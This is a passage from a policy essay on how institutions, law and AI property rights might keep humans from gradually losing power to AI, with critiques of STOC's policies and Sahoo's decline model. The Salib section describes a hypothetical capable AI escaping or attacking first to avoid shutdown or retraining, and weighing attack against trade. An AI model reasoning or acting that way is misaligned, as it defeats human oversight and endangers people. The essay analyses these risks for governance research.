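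The power could weaken in other ways. A regulator that could test AI only with the help of AI would, like the reviewer, have nothing to check the results against. A government whose army or tax office depended on a company's models would hesitate to block that company's next model.

The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harm as the measure that would give other duties consequences. The SAFE AI Act includes a version of this, making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability works best when a particular victim can identify a specific injury. A person can sue if an AI agent empties their bank account, but it is hard to see who could sue if voters gradually lost influence over the budget.

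### How a conference protected human understanding

Institutions can also change their own rules without waiting for a legislature, as STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, did for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding those problems or why anyone cares about them. The organisers feared a flood of submissions and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions.

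The 99-member STOC programme committee debated and voted for several changes, which it calls experiments. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. All submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The call for papers requires every author to be human. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantive uses.

An author must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, which should reflect the author's own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A paper with a correct and important theorem could therefore be rejected because none of its listed authors could explain it.

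STOC's limit of five submissions per author did not keep the total down. The conference had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its public list shows 1,665 submissions. The limit does not stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one paper each. ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, therefore limits ICLR authors to 20 papers and newcomers to one, yet its submissions tripled to 60,000. Nobody knows how many papers either conference would have received without its limit.

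The talks look more promising because they test what the organisers care about. Watching all 1,665 once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member, which is feasible. Watching ten times as many would not be, and the committee would probably have AI do it. The talks would also be a much less useful test if AI became good at coaching people to sound as if they understood.

Other conferences are trying different rules. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, announced that their conference on fairness and accountability in computing would drop its ban on AI-written text and require disclosure instead. AISTATS, which covers AI and statistics, forbids reviewers to delegate their judgement to AI, whereas STOC lets them use AI if the authors consent. This variety is useful because researchers can compare the results in a few years. But a conference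 can impose rules only because researchers want a place on its programme, and they would have less reason to want one if employers stopped caring where work was published.

### Property and contract rights for AI

Some writers hope to protect people by giving AI systems legal rights. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the law professor Peter Salib explains a proposal he developed with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They consider highly capable AI systems whose goals differ somewhat from ours. Under current law, a company that discovers such a goal can switch the system off or retrain it. The system therefore has a reason to escape or attack first. People have a reason to expect this and act even earlier, and neither side can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

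Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A contract not to destroy humanity would be worthless, since no court would survive to enforce it. But a court could still enforce an ordinary trade, such as an AI curing a disease in return for computing time. Each trade leaves both sides better off and gives them a reason to stay on good terms so they can trade again.

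Suppose a successful attack on people would bring an AI a one-time gain of 50 units. Trade with people brings it 4 units a year, and it values each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's. Endless trade is then worth 4/0.05, or 80 units, so the AI prefers peace. If people have less to sell and trade brings only 2 units a year, trade is worth 40 units and the AI prefers to attack. Salib accepts that the proposal would not work for an AI so powerful that it had nothing to fear from people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* adds that the gains from trade disappear as AI stops depending on people, so rights based on trade would weaken just when people most needed them.

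In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Guive Assadi, a writer who works at an AI company, imagines people who don't need to sell anything because they live entirely on income from land and shares while AI does all the work. He argues that AI systems would respect this property because they would own property too. Assadi compares these property owners to Alaskans, whose possessions are worth perhaps a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take everything, but then every state would fear that it was next. He also notes that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories in Russia, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

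Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objects that Alaskans are useful and people in this future would not be, so AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing, and the property of productive systems would seem quite safe. Assadi answers that newer models will eventually make every current AI system useless too, so a system that expects to live on its savings one day has good reason to oppose a rule that takes everything from those who produce nothing.

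There is a historical counterexample to this reply. When the American government drove the Cherokee off their land in the 1830s, white settlers still trusted their own titles. They did not expect to lose their land next, because everyone could see the line between settlers and Cherokee. A line between humans and AI would be at least as clear. Assadi's argument would be stronger if AI systems disagreed about where to draw that line, or if people and AI systems owned so many things jointly that nobody could separate their property.

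Secure property rights would still not guarantee that people kept power. Sahoo, writing on AI and government, cites a 2025 essay by Ben Millidge titled *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Owners do have some influence in the future Assadi describes, since AI firms would make what owners wanted to buy. But suppose people own 90% of all assets and spend much of their income, so that their wealth grows by 3% a year, while AI systems reinvest nearly everything and grow theirs by 10%. People would own less than half of all assets after 34 years and about 1% after a century, even though nobody had stolen anything. AI firms would then have little reason to make what people wanted.

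### Who enforces the law

Robin Hanson, an economist whom Mohseni cites, thinks it matters less whether AI shares people's values than whether everybody accepts the same law. Under a stable law, people could live on what they own, as pensioners do. Mohseni agrees that a law would protect people if it still bound AI after they had lost all leverage, but asks who would enforce it. If another AI system enforces it, people's safety depends on how much that system cares about them. If a constraint built into each system makes it obey the law, that constraint is itself a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, people's safety depends on whoever controls it.

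Chakraborty's equations leave out this difficulty, because in them governance stabilises coexistence no matter who governs. Any country faces the same difficulty, since somebody must restrain the police. Countries manage this without a final enforcer because courts, voters, soldiers and officials can each make trouble for anyone who ignores the rules. Assadi's proposal depends on a similar arrangement among AI systems, which would protect people only if enough of those systems gained something by enforcing human rights as well as their own.

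Mohseni therefore recommends that people use their leverage while they have it. Governments should measure how much AI still depends on people, as well as how capable it is, and should preserve some way to make AI worse off if it breaks an agreement.

### Institutions that speed up the loss

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions, described so far as a defence, can also worsen humans' loss of influence. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect less visible dangers. Suppose AI systems choose which events officials hear about, and favour whatever attracts attention. A ministry then keeps moving money and staff to the latest emergency, and its forecasters leave because nobody lets them finish their work. Careful discussion starts to look like a delay, so the ministry gives more decisions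 to AI, and eventually it has nobody left who could contest them.

Sahoo represents the ability of people in an institution to contest AI decisions by a number, C:

next C = C·(1 − δ·D − α)

D is the share of decisions that people delegate, δ is the yearly loss of ability from full delegation, and α is the further yearly loss when people don't use that ability. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything therefore loses 17% of its remaining ability each year, and half of its original ability within four years.

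The equation contains nothing that could raise capacity (C). People in this model cannot hire, train or practise, so the permanent loss is an assumption. Sahoo varies the rate of decline and finds that capacity passes a point of no return after 8 to 50 years. Any number that shrinks by a steady percentage eventually passes any threshold above zero, so these results do not support the paper's suggestion that the conclusion is robust. If training restored 0.1 a year, C would settle at about 0.59, even with everything delegated.

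Sahoo also looks for the pattern in the US federal budget, where spending on prevention reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper gives the 2007 figure as about 86% of federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so $150 billion was under 6%. The 86% must be wrong or refer to something else. Most of the period also came before AI had any part in budgeting. At best, the figures show that emergencies can crowd out prevention in a government run by people.

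The verbal argument is better than the equation. One of its most useful ideas is that a procedure for challenging AI decisions can make matters worse by reassuring people. Suppose a benefits office keeps a public register of complaints, but an AI system reviews them and rejects nearly all. The register makes the office look accountable, so it can more easily delegate further decisions to AI. Sahoo suggests tracking how often officials challenge AI recommendations. A falling rate could mean that officials are deferring more or that the recommendations are getting better. An office could find out which by planting some bad recommendations and seeing whether officials challenge them.

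### Keeping a way back

Designers can make decisions to delegate easier to reverse. In 2006 Dutch campaigners showed on television how to tamper with the voting computers that most of the country used. Within two years the government had withdrawn the machines, and voters went back to paper ballots. The protest succeeded partly because the old method was still available. Volunteers could learn to count ballots in an evening, and no other part of the government depended on the machines.

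An organisation that adopts AI can preserve these conditions by keeping one branch running without AI, storing its records in a form that people can read, and signing contracts that expire unless somebody makes the case for renewing them. An arrangement with an expiry date ends by default, so people have to organise to keep it rather than to stop it. Expiry dates work less well for services that nobody is willing to interrupt, because renewal then becomes a formality.

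Keeping people competent requires regular work without AI and tests of whether they can still do that work. Airport scanners insert false images of weapons into scans of luggage to keep staff alert and measure what they miss. A hospital could similarly insert a few false recommendations among those from its AI. The false alarms would annoy doctors, but the hospital would learn how many of them still examined the medical images themselves.

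Approval means more when reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. This takes longer, so an office with a thousand cases could do it for fifty chosen at random. Reviewers also need to be able to reject the system's recommendation without risking their careers. If they must explain every rejection in writing but never an approval, they have an incentive to approve.

Sahoo proposes that governments protect prevention budgets so that only a large majority can change them, require people to discuss important decisions however good the AI's recommendation is, and limit corporate money in politics. In the paper's simulations, protected budgets delay the point of no return from about 18 years to 38, though these numbers come from the same one-sided model of decline. The proposals are still reasonable, but a budget that needs a large majority to change also gives today's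 voters less influence, because it is harder for them to correct.

### Restraint when rivals carry on

All of these designs take time or money, and a firm that adopts them alone may lose to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both have people check their AI's decisions. A firm that drops the checks while its rival keeps them earns 12, and the rival earns 5. If both drop them, each earns 8, because mistakes drive customers away. Whatever the other firm does, each earns more by dropping the checks, so both drop them and earn 8 instead of 10.

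A rule that applies to every firm can solve this problem. If dropping the checks brings an expected penalty of more than 3, each firm does better by keeping them, whatever the other does. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 6. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) applies this reasoning to independent monitors, which some AI companies favour, and argues that the law should require every company to have them. The senator later introduced the MONITOR Act.

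Regulators in different countries face a similar problem. If only one country imposes the penalty, its firm keeps the checks and earns 5, while a foreign rival without them earns 12. The government then has a reason to relax the penalty, even if every official thinks it is wise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that international meetings on AI have turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. It also reports that regulators are beginning to agree that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. Publication makes it easier to compare companies and catch broken promises, but it does not by itself prevent companies from making weak promises.

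In the United States, the dispute is about whether federal law should replace state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful on balance. The three December proposals all leave stronger state laws in place. People can then turn to their state if the federal regulator is weak, and a single large state can set the standard for the whole country if companies would rather not build a separate version for it.

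Differences between countries also make a uniform loss of influence less likely. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its strong protection for workers, to absorb the shock of AI differently from the United States or China. Some places might therefore keep people in charge for decades longer, and others could learn from them. But the cautious places would have to stay rich and secure enough to resist pressure from the rest. A place with a large market has an advantage because it can require foreign companies that sell there to follow its rules.

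Rivals can coordinate when each can see what the other is doing. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which are hard to hide and easy to count. The limits lasted more than a decade, until Japan withdrew. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so governments could probably verify a limit on computing power. They would find it much harder to verify that people were still making the decisions in another country's ministries, because a minister's signature looks the same whether or not the minister has read the document.
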